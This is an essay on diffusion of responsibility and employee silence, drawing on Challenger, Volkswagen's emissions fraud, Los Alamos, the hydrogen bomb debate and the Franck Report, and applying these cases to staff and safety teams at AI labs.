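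Vaughan's theory is less convincing about the half hour in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation not to launch. The engineers had got used to some erosion, but not to launching at 26°F, and Boisjoly recalled that nobody in the room had argued for it. The two explanations are compatible. After years of successful flights with damaged seals, Marshall's officials expected unusually good evidence from anyone who wanted to stop a launch, and Thiokol's managers gave in when they couldn't provide it.

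Gradual acceptance makes the problem of many hands worse because it spreads the contributing decisions over years. Each waiver seemed reasonable in light of the previous one, and nobody at any meeting decided that burned seals were acceptable on a crewed spacecraft. An AI lab could end up in the same position if it tolerated slightly weaker test results with each release.

### Volkswagen's engineers

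Thiokol's engineers lost an argument about an uncertain danger, whereas Volkswagen's engineers helped build something they knew was wrong. According to the Department of Justice, they began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on pollution. When they realized the engine couldn't both meet the limits and satisfy customers, they turned to software that recognized an official emissions test. The software switched on the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

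Some of the engineers objected, according to Autocar's summary of the facts Volkswagen later admitted in a plea agreement. The software came from a system developed at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, whose engineers had warned that it should "absolutely not be used" in the United States. When engineers on the project questioned whether using it was proper, a manager told them to go ahead and not to get caught. They objected again in 2007, and managers overruled them again. The company then refined the software and used it for years.

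After American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, leadership tried to move responsibility downward. Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that the fraud had not been a corporate decision and blamed a couple of software engineers. The company contradicted him when it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods under false statements, as set out in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. An outside engineering firm, IAV, also agreed to plead guilty and pay a $35 million penalty for helping to design and test the software, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

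The project survived two rounds of objections because managers ordered the engineers to continue, but this doesn't show that the engineers trusted their managers' moral judgment. When a boss tells engineers not to get caught, it strongly suggests that the boss also thinks the plan is wrong. Fear, loyalty and ambition are more likely reasons the engineers continued.

American courts did not accept orders as an excuse. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software from the start, pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. His lawyer said he had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer, but in 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators in California, said he had followed a script that his superiors had approved. The same judge called him a key conspirator and sentenced him to seven years.

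A German court in Braunschweig convicted four more former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, got four and a half years. Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), got two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences, the shorter of which went to the highest-ranking of the four, a former head of development for the Volkswagen brand.

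Automobilwoche reported that the verdict was not yet final and that those convicted saw themselves as scapegoats. They had some reason to, since the trial of Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until 2015, began in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. If more senior people escape punishment, that is unfair to Hadler and Jelden, but it doesn't make them innocent.

The courts did roughly what Thompson recommended and judged each defendant individually. They could do so because cheating on the tests was clearly illegal and the company's records showed who had known about it. After an AI accident, there would often be no clearly illegal act and no record of who knew what. An engineer who signs an honest report that half the tests haven't run may well have broken no law, even if the release ends in disaster.

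### Software and AI workers without the power to act

In 2022 and 2023, researchers studied what happened when people in the software industry thought their work was unethical. The findings are dated because AI companies have changed a great deal since then, but they show how often people felt responsible for things they had no authority to change.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses collected between May and August 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Participants volunteered because they had ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Most interviewees worked on "smart" machines of some kind, but only one worked for a large technology company at the time.

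Objections were more likely to succeed if they didn't threaten the company's goals. When one engineer reported a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes, his company investigated eagerly and found a data entry error. The same engineer also worked on software that decided who could get flood insurance, and his client wanted to round off the GPS coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied coverage to some owners. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, at a payday lender, thought it was pointless to object because he would in effect be asking the founders to close the business.

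These engineers weren't displacing responsibility, and some felt so responsible that they became anxious or depressed. Widder and colleagues conclude that training people to spot ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to fix them. Their conclusion is convincing for the people they studied, but they recruited people with ethical concerns, so the study would miss anyone who never had any because they assumed ethics was the boss's job.

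For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The ethics workers said their colleagues were usually friendly and interested, but the ethics workers had no authority to demand changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and often asked for advice only after engineers had trained the model, when changing it would cause a delay.

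One of them, an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that the company would lose more by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down. He never saw evidence that strong. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof. Reorganizations also made the intern's work harder, and he had three bosses in three months.

An ethics team can also make it easier for everyone else to stop thinking about ethics. Some product teams tried to hand all of it to the ethics workers. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and reviewed its launches. Academics had repeatedly criticized that company for racial bias in its algorithms. In such cases, ethics workers are responsible for decisions that product managers still control. One worker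 left his company because he would have had to tell teams to cancel a launch, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if he did.

A more recent survey suggests that most developers would do what they were told. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. They asked what the developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. In response, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the issue with someone. The sample wasn't representative, and the example is ambiguous, since many legitimate security features could be misused for spying. But people tend to overestimate how much they would resist, as the obedience experiments found, so the share who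 would really object may be lower than 26%.

In the same survey, 81% said the personal beliefs of their company's chief executive or founder had a fair amount or a great deal of influence on its products. Among developers at small start-ups, 38% said their product was harming society overall, compared with 11% at large firms. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may build riskier products, or that people at large firms may be more careful about what they admit. Diffusion of responsibility could also explain the gap, since it is easier to overlook your own part in a harm when thousands of people work on the product, but the survey didn't test this.

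### When companies break up safety and ethics teams

Some companies have broken up the teams whose job was to raise these problems. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes two early cases. Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the risks of large language models, although the company said she had resigned. In 2023 Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual staff into its product teams.

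OpenAI has since made several similar changes. In 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on social media that the team had been struggling to get computing power. That October, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had also broken up Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to its staff and the public. OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July.

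A team's work can continue after the team is broken up. OpenAI still tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and its Safety Advisory Group still reviews the results. Moving safety staff into product teams could even help, because the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had the most influence when they got involved early.

But someone who joins a product team usually reports to a manager with a launch date to meet, and her own promotion may depend on meeting it too. A separate team can disagree without that manager's permission, although Superalignment's shortage of computing power suggests that independence helps little without resources. If a company moves its safety staff into product teams, it should let them report problems directly to whoever approves the release. Otherwise a product manager can decide, as Mulloy did, that the matter is already resolved.

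## Why committed staff keep building: mission, competition, pay and hiring

Thiokol's managers had to overrule engineers who wanted to stop. Many leaders never need to overrule anyone, because their staff want to keep going. Staff may believe in the goal, enjoy the work, fear what a competitor would do or own shares in the company. They also might not have joined if they had thought the work was very dangerous. Someone who continues for these reasons hasn't necessarily left the decision to anyone else, and she can sincerely say that she has made up her own mind.

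### Los Alamos after the German threat

Fear of a German bomb brought many scientists to Los Alamos, but the work sped up after that fear was gone. American intelligence learned in late 1944 that the German effort had failed. Shortly afterwards, Los Alamos scientists began working six-day weeks, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of *Day After Trinity*, a documentary about Robert Oppenheimer. His brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, recalled that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He didn't think the war with Japan was the reason. "The machinery had caught us in its trap," he said, and everyone was anxious to make the bomb work.

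Robert Wilson, a physicist who led the laboratory's research division and had been a pacifist before the war, did try to start a discussion. In 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", as staff called the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would make trouble and suggested that he drop the idea. Wilson went ahead and invited Oppenheimer. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he remembered about 20 people meeting in a very cold building between January and April. In the documentary he put the number at 30 to 50.

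Wilson and his colleagues discussed why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. Governments were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and he argued that they shouldn't plan the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. Wilson and his colleagues also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war if nobody had seen it work. They agreed to go back to the laboratory and finish the bomb.

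This argument depended on testing the bomb before delegates signed the United Nations Charter, but they signed it on June 26, 1945, three weeks before the first test. The argument also supported showing the world a bomb rather than dropping one on a city, and Wilson himself favored a demonstration. He later described the group's reasoning as a rationalization. He had ignored Oppenheimer's advice not to hold the meeting, so he wasn't simply deferring when he found Oppenheimer's argument convincing. But staff who want to finish a project may not look closely at a reason for finishing it, especially when it comes from a director they admire.

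Wilson said in the documentary that he would like to think he could have walked away when Germany surrendered, and that he couldn't understand why he hadn't. He said leaving "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who had done it. But Joseph Rotblat had left months earlier, once the German threat was gone. *Rotblat Account* explains that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat keep his reason secret, so he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore didn't know that anyone had refused to continue.

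Rotblat wondered why so few others left. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he also cited Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war as a reason. But he thought people with such reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were "quite content to leave it to others" to decide how to use their work.

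Rotblat's description of moral deference is unusually direct, but he had limited evidence for it. He couldn't discuss the question with colleagues once he had announced that he was leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones. Because he left, he may also have judged those who stayed too harshly. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people, which was a serious reason to hurry, regardless of what Frank Oppenheimer remembered decades later.

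Momentum better explains the lack of discussion than the decision to stay. Wilson often worked to exhaustion and came back on weekends, which made it hard to stop and think. Hans Bethe recalled in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Day after Trinity*, the second part of the same documentary, that the scientists first felt fulfillment after the bombing and only then asked, "What have we done?"

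### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later, many of the same scientists did stop to think. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, then asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, which they called the "Super", would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen instead of splitting uranium or plutonium.

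All eight members at the meeting opposed the all-out effort. In General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. In a separate opinion in the same report, the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. The report also urged the commission to work harder on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the eight weren't against nuclear weapons in general.

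The committee also had technical doubts. The Super would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors had to make. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and it wasn't clear that the bomb would destroy a larger area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Even so, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

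In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission told President Truman that it could not settle the question itself. Truman decided on January 31, 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb should continue. The work went badly until early 1951, when Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a better design. In the Teller–Ulam design, radiation from an atomic explosion squeezes a separate supply of fusion fuel until it ignites. The first full test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

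Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after seeing the 1951 design. He explained why at his security clearance hearing in 1954. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified, and you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He doubted that his committee would have written the same report in 1949 if it had known about that design.

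This is the most famous evidence that scientists build things because the problem is attractive. The moral objection of 1949 didn't depend on the design, since a weapon of genocide is no more acceptable if it works well. Either the committee's technical doubts had mattered more than its strong language suggested, or an elegant solution made the moral objection easier to set aside.

But by 1951 the president had also made his decision, and the United States was at war in Korea. Soviet physicists could also find the method behind the new design, which weakened one of the committee's arguments, that the Soviet Union might well fail to build such a bomb within a decade.

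Oppenheimer was also defending himself. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him, so it helped him to present that opposition as a technical judgment that he had changed when the facts changed. The commission still revoked his clearance, and the government did not void that decision until 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Rotblat's colleagues told him that they had stayed out of curiosity. Their account is better evidence for technical attraction, because curiosity is a poor excuse for building a bomb and so they had little to gain by admitting to it.

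Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but joined after the Korean War began. He later said that somebody else would have built it if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to argue for disarmament from the inside.

### If we stop, someone less careful will do it

Many people at AI labs reason as Bethe did. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who criticized the Pentagon deal, wrote that colleagues "absolutely do argue" that if they or their company stopped, someone else would do the same work. He was replying to Vojta Kovarik's online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. The argument needs four premises:

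1. If our lab stops, another lab will build the same technology anyway.
2. The lab that takes our place will be less careful.
3. If we continue, the careless lab is less likely to lead, or we gain influence that we can use to make the technology safer.
4. This benefit is larger than the danger our own work adds.

The claim that somebody will build it anyway is often true. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design them, thought Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity. But scientists at Los Alamos had also believed that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and they were wrong. It also matters how soon somebody else would build it. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that they could not prevent a hydrogen bomb if one was possible, only delay it by some years. He meant this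 as a reason to go ahead, but a delay of a few years can matter a lot if people use it to prepare.

A competitor's behavior isn't always fixed, either. Fermi and Rabi thought a mutual pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect any test. Training an AI model produces no fallout to detect, so a similar pledge between labs would need some other means of checking. Still, Amodei and other leading figures at AI companies have asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI, which would make competitors' behavior less fixed.

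The belief that the other lab would be less careful is harder to defend. Another commenter on Kovarik's essay found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. Staff at the most careful lab would be right about that, but they can't all be right, because if the least careful lab closed, its replacement would be more careful. Staff at both labs would probably make the same argument about irresponsible competitors. An engineer who wants to know which of the two she works for needs evidence from outside her lab, such as how its testing and security compare with those of the others.

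Even a more careful lab has to do some good by staying in the race. The commenter listed several ways it could, such as using its reputation to argue for better laws, or taking cheap safety measures that another company would skip and so proving that they are cheap. This is a reasonable plan if the company does these things. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee rejected a similar claim about the hydrogen bomb. Its majority argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet attack with its existing atomic bombs. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later judged the committee's advice basically correct (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*).

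A lab can also be more careful than its competitors and still increase the risk of a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if a careless lab leads the field and 6% if a careful one does. If the careful lab enters the competition with an even chance of leading, the risk falls from 10% to 8%. But its entry may also push both labs to test less and release sooner. If that adds more than two percentage points, the careful lab has increased the overall risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people who estimate them usually work for one of the competing labs.

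An individual engineer can make the same argument, since the company will replace her if she refuses. Kovarik notes that finding a replacement takes time and that the replacement will probably be less skilled, because otherwise the company would have hired that person already. Her refusal therefore has some effect, though usually a small one. The argument would also excuse clear wrongdoing. A Volkswagen engineer could have said, probably correctly, that someone else would write the cheating software if he didn't, but it would still have been wrong for him to write it.

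### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board brought them back and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman returned within five days.

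The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, so the staff were defying the people formally in charge while supporting the leader they worked for every day. People have explained the staff's behavior in three ways.

One explanation is loyalty. Three senior researchers resigned on the first night, before there was a letter to sign or an offer from Microsoft. The theory of engaged followership holds that people follow leaders whose cause they share. If that is right, they might resign when someone removes their leader.

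Money could also explain why employees threatened to leave. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if the company fell apart. A Microsoft executive publicly promised to match their pay, but they couldn't be sure how he would treat their shares. An employee who cared only about money therefore had good reason to threaten to leave and hope the threat worked.

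The letter is evidence that employees distrusted the board. Its signers complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, and claimed that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave fuller reasons only in May 2024, when she said that Altman hadn't told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Given what employees knew in November 2023, it was reasonable for them to doubt the board's unexplained decision.

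If the board had published its reasons on the first day, people who distrusted it might have reconsidered, while those who were loyal to Altman or worried about their shares would still have signed the letter. Because the board said so little, nobody can tell how many people were in each group. Social pressure must have added some names too, because by Monday evening the few who hadn't signed were conspicuous.

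The signature of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, is easier to interpret because he was a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, so he knew the board's reasons. He signed anyway, and wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He seems to have cared most about keeping the company together, and many of his colleagues probably felt the same. People can feel that attachment without trusting Altman's moral judgment, but it makes it hard for them to support a decision that might destroy the company, even if the decision is right.

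### Shares and silence

Shares can also affect whether staff report a problem, because an employee who exposes wrongdoing may reduce the value of her own savings and those of her friends at work. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied this in companies accused of misreporting their finances. Their evidence concerns stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Options become more valuable when the share price rises, and misreporting usually pushes the price up.

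Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and found that companies granted more options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting. According to Fortune (2017), these companies granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that were not accused, and their grants fell by 32% after it ended. Companies that no insider exposed had granted 78% more options than those that whistleblowers reported. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that grants averaged 2.49% of all shares at the misreporting companies and 1.62% at the others. This gap is much larger than 14%, presumably because the 14% figure allows for other differences between the companies.

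Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by granting stock options, which give employees a reason to keep quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for research to rule out other explanations. For example, a company with a fast-rising share price may find options an attractive way to pay people, even if no one there is thinking about whistleblowers. Some of the companies that no insider reported may also have had less to report, since the sample includes accusations as well as proven fraud.

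Ownership could even make people more willing to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that anyone who plans to hold shares for a long time should want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. This depends on when employees can sell, because someone who can sell next month gains if the fraud stays hidden until then, while someone who has to wait five years may lose everything if it comes out in the third year.

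Staff at an AI lab probably have a weaker financial reason to stay silent about most safety concerns than staff at these companies had to stay silent about accounting fraud. Fraud inflates the share price, so exposing it brings the price down. A warning that a model is dangerous might delay a release and cost the company money, but investors might also ignore it or take it as a sign that the model is powerful. The financial pressure was much stronger for people leaving OpenAI under its old exit agreements, which directly threatened their vested equity.

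Money may influence what staff believe more than what they say. An engineer whose shares would pay for a house has a reason to hope the risk is small, and she may accept reassuring evidence more readily. Gao doubts that money drives most of his senior colleagues. He guesses that very able people who care mainly about money leave after a few years, and that many who remain want to achieve something in machine learning or help shape the future. If he is right, paying senior staff less would change little.

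### Who joins and who stays

The beliefs of a company's staff also depend on who agreed to work there. Kovarik describes how a company could take a terrible risk even if every employee were decent and sincere. If people's estimates of the risk vary, and the company attracts only those who think it is acceptably low, all its employees will honestly believe that the work is safe enough, even if nobody planned it that way.

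Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people could work at a lab, and the true chance that its work leads to a disaster is 10%, though nobody knows this figure. People's estimates are right on average and follow a normal distribution centered on 10% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall between 6% and 14%. Suppose also that only people whose estimate is below 6% are willing to join.

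That cutoff is one standard deviation below the average. About 15.9% of a normal distribution lies below it, so about 159 people join. Their average estimate is the overall average minus the standard deviation times φ(1)/Φ(−1), where φ(1), about 0.242, is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation from its center, and Φ(−1), about 0.159, is the share of people below the cutoff. This gives 10 − 4 × 0.242/0.159, or about 3.9%, so the typical employee thinks the work is less than half as dangerous as it is.

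The employees' estimates also vary less than the candidates' did, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points compared with 4. An engineer who asks her colleagues whether she is being complacent will hear numbers close to her own and may feel reassured. Averaging people's estimates usually cancels out individual mistakes, but it doesn't help here because the people who would have raised the average don't work there.

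Less strict selection can matter too. If only people with estimates above 10% stayed away, 500 would join, and their average estimate would be about 6.8%.

The model assumes that people decide whether to join based only on their risk estimate, and that everyone uses the same cutoff. In reality people also care about pay, interesting work and where they live, which would weaken the effect. The model also assumes that nobody changes their mind after joining, but insiders see evidence that outsiders don't, and it could raise or lower their risk estimates. The bell curve gives about six of the 1,000 people an impossible estimate below zero, but counting these as zero barely changes the average.

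This example depends most on the assumption that the candidates are right on average. If the true risk were 4%, the same selection would produce a workforce with very accurate estimates, and the people who stayed away would be wrong. Selection makes staff less worried than the candidates as a whole, but we can't infer from this which group is closer to the truth.

Some people also join because they are worried. A researcher who thinks the risk is 20% may join a safety team to reduce it, and a lab known for caution may attract many like her. Hiring them would raise the average risk estimate among staff and add some disagreement, but mostly within the safety teams. The people building the most capable models could still be about as confident as the example suggests.

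Gao thinks selective hiring is "very real" at OpenAI. He says many people who worry about AI causing human extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. He guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues don't consider extinction a serious possibility. He saw little sign that the company fired people for worrying about it, although he wrote this before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Gao is only one employee and was guessing, but his account suggests that selection continues after hiring, because the remaining staff look a little more unanimous each time a worried person resigns.

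He also said that for most people a job is just a job, and that many of his colleagues have no strong beliefs about where the technology is heading. The model leaves out such people, who never estimated the risk rather than underestimating it. Confident colleagues might change their minds if they saw new evidence, but people who have never considered the question have to become interested in it first.

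A lab could check how much selection affects its staff's views by asking people who turn down its job offers, and people who resign, how dangerous they think the work is. If they rated the danger much higher than current staff do, leaders would have a reason to discount their staff's confidence and their own.

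## Objecting inside the organization

Whatever a lab's hiring practices, some of its staff will think that a particular release is too dangerous. Leaders can consider that view only if they hear it, and research on ordinary workplaces suggests that leaders often don't hear employees' concerns.

### Why people keep quiet

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken tried to explain why everyone in a company can know about a problem without telling the boss. They thought this silence began with managers who dislike criticism and assume that employees are selfish, management knows best, and disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions at the top and rarely ask for feedback. Staff then compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless and risky.

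This theory had no data behind it, but Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Asked why, 30% said they feared being seen as negative, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would do no good, and 22.5% feared retaliation. The order might change in a larger sample, but retaliation was clearly only one worry among several.

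Someone who keeps quiet for these reasons isn't deferring. She still thinks her boss is wrong, although he may take her silence for agreement.

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. She came to the idea through a result she described in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She surveyed staff in eight hospital nursing units about their teamwork and leadership, while other investigators spent six months counting medication errors. The units with better ratings tended to have more recorded errors, the opposite of what she had expected. The rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 per 1,000 patient days.

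Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better units were simply more willing to report errors. She had a research assistant, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, rank the units by how openly people talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates. Eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden. But the result suggests caution for any lab that counts safety complaints, since a low number may mean that little is wrong or that staff are afraid to report problems.

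Even a friendly boss may not hear much. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company, and about half said it wasn't safe to speak up (*Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak*, 2007). In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), the two traced part of this silence to unwritten rules that people take for granted in any job:

- Don't criticize something the boss may have helped create.
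- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

In their surveys, people who believed these rules more strongly kept quiet more often. The rule about data is especially harmful in safety work. An engineer worried that half the hacking tests haven't run has no data from those tests, just as Roger Boisjoly had no numbers for an O-ring at 26°F. A director who wants to hear such worries has to ask for them before anyone can prove them.

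### The Franck Report

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago broke most of these rules in the summer of 1945. On June 2, Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, told senior staff about the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on the bomb. Byers thinks Compton probably didn't tell them that the committee would recommend using the bomb immediately. The laboratory set up its own committee to write what the Department of Energy calls a "second opinion". Its chair was James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Germany after Hitler took power, and its six other members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg.

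The Franck Report, dated June 11, was mainly about the world after the war. It argued that the United States couldn't keep the basic science secret, so other countries would have atomic bombs within years. American cities would then be in danger, and the only lasting protection would be an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. Other countries would sign one only if they trusted the United States, and that would be difficult if it had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning.

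Franck's committee therefore wanted to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited area. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use it with the support of its allies and the American public. If the government thought an agreement was unlikely, the committee preferred to postpone even the demonstration, because secrecy would delay the arms race.

The scientists wrote that their knowledge of the science and their long "preoccupation with its world-wide implications" obliged them to offer suggestions, though they didn't claim to be experts in diplomacy. This modest claim was reasonable, since very few people outside the project had been able to think about the subject. Their argument was weaker on the war itself, because people were dying every day in Asia and the Pacific, and a failed demonstration might have prolonged the fighting.

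Compton sent the report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson with a memo that made it easier to dismiss. He complained that the report didn't mention the lives the bomb might save, or the warning its use would give the world about future wars. Byers points out that the report mentioned both. Compton also assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel, which advised the Interim Committee, would consider the matter within days. He was one of the four physicists on the panel, so he helped judge the objection he had delivered.

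The report also came late, after the Interim Committee had taken a position. Stimson had told President Truman on June 6 that the committee favored an attack without warning as soon as possible. The Chicago scientists got their answer when the panel rejected a demonstration on June 16 and the committee agreed five days later.

### A poll and a petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who had just taken over as the laboratory's director, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels gave 150 of them five options:

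| How should the United States use the new weapons? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way is militarily most effective at ending the war with few American losses | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
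| A public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

People have drawn very different conclusions from these numbers. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who managed the project's sites for General Leslie Groves, added the first two rows and reported that 61% favored using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. Gest recounts that *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows in 1960 and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Compton added the first three rows in his memoir and wrote that 87% had voted for military use, at least if other means failed.

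Much of the confusion comes from the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", which Daniels didn't define. It could mean bombing a naval base or exploding a bomb where it would hurt few people. But however people read it, only 15% chose to leave the method entirely to military judgment, and 72% wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the full use of the bomb. A leader who asks staff an ambiguous survey question can easily find support in the answers for a decision already made.

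Meanwhile, Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. Some colleagues objected to the wording of his first draft, and the final version, dated July 17, was more moderate. Its signers accepted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". But they thought such attacks on Japan could not be justified unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They also asked Truman to consider the moral responsibilities involved before deciding.

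*Petition to the President of the United States, July 17, 1945*, a reprint of the text, gives the number of signers as 70. Gest searched the National Archives and found 67 names from Chicago and about 152 across all versions, including a separate text from Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. Gest disputes another writer's claim that Oppenheimer formally banned it. A ban may have been unnecessary once Teller had agreed not to circulate it.

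Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He put the petition in an envelope addressed to the president and asked that only someone authorized to open Truman's mail open it. On July 19 he gave it to Compton, who passed it to Nichols. Nichols sent it to Groves on July 25, the day the Army issued the order to drop the bombs. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put it in a secret file. There is no sign that Truman ever saw it.

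Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, explained the decision to withhold the scientists' petition from Truman in a 1946 memorandum. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that scientists had had an adequate chance to give their views through the Scientific Panel, and that Truman was abroad. But the panel had argued against what the signers wanted, so it could hardly speak for them. If officials may withhold an objection because the matter is settled, they can defeat any objection by delaying it until the decision has been made.

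Nichols recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help "control the individual activities" of scientists with political ideas and keep them in official channels. So even a leader who passes on an objection may be trying to manage the people who made it, without intending to reconsider the decision.

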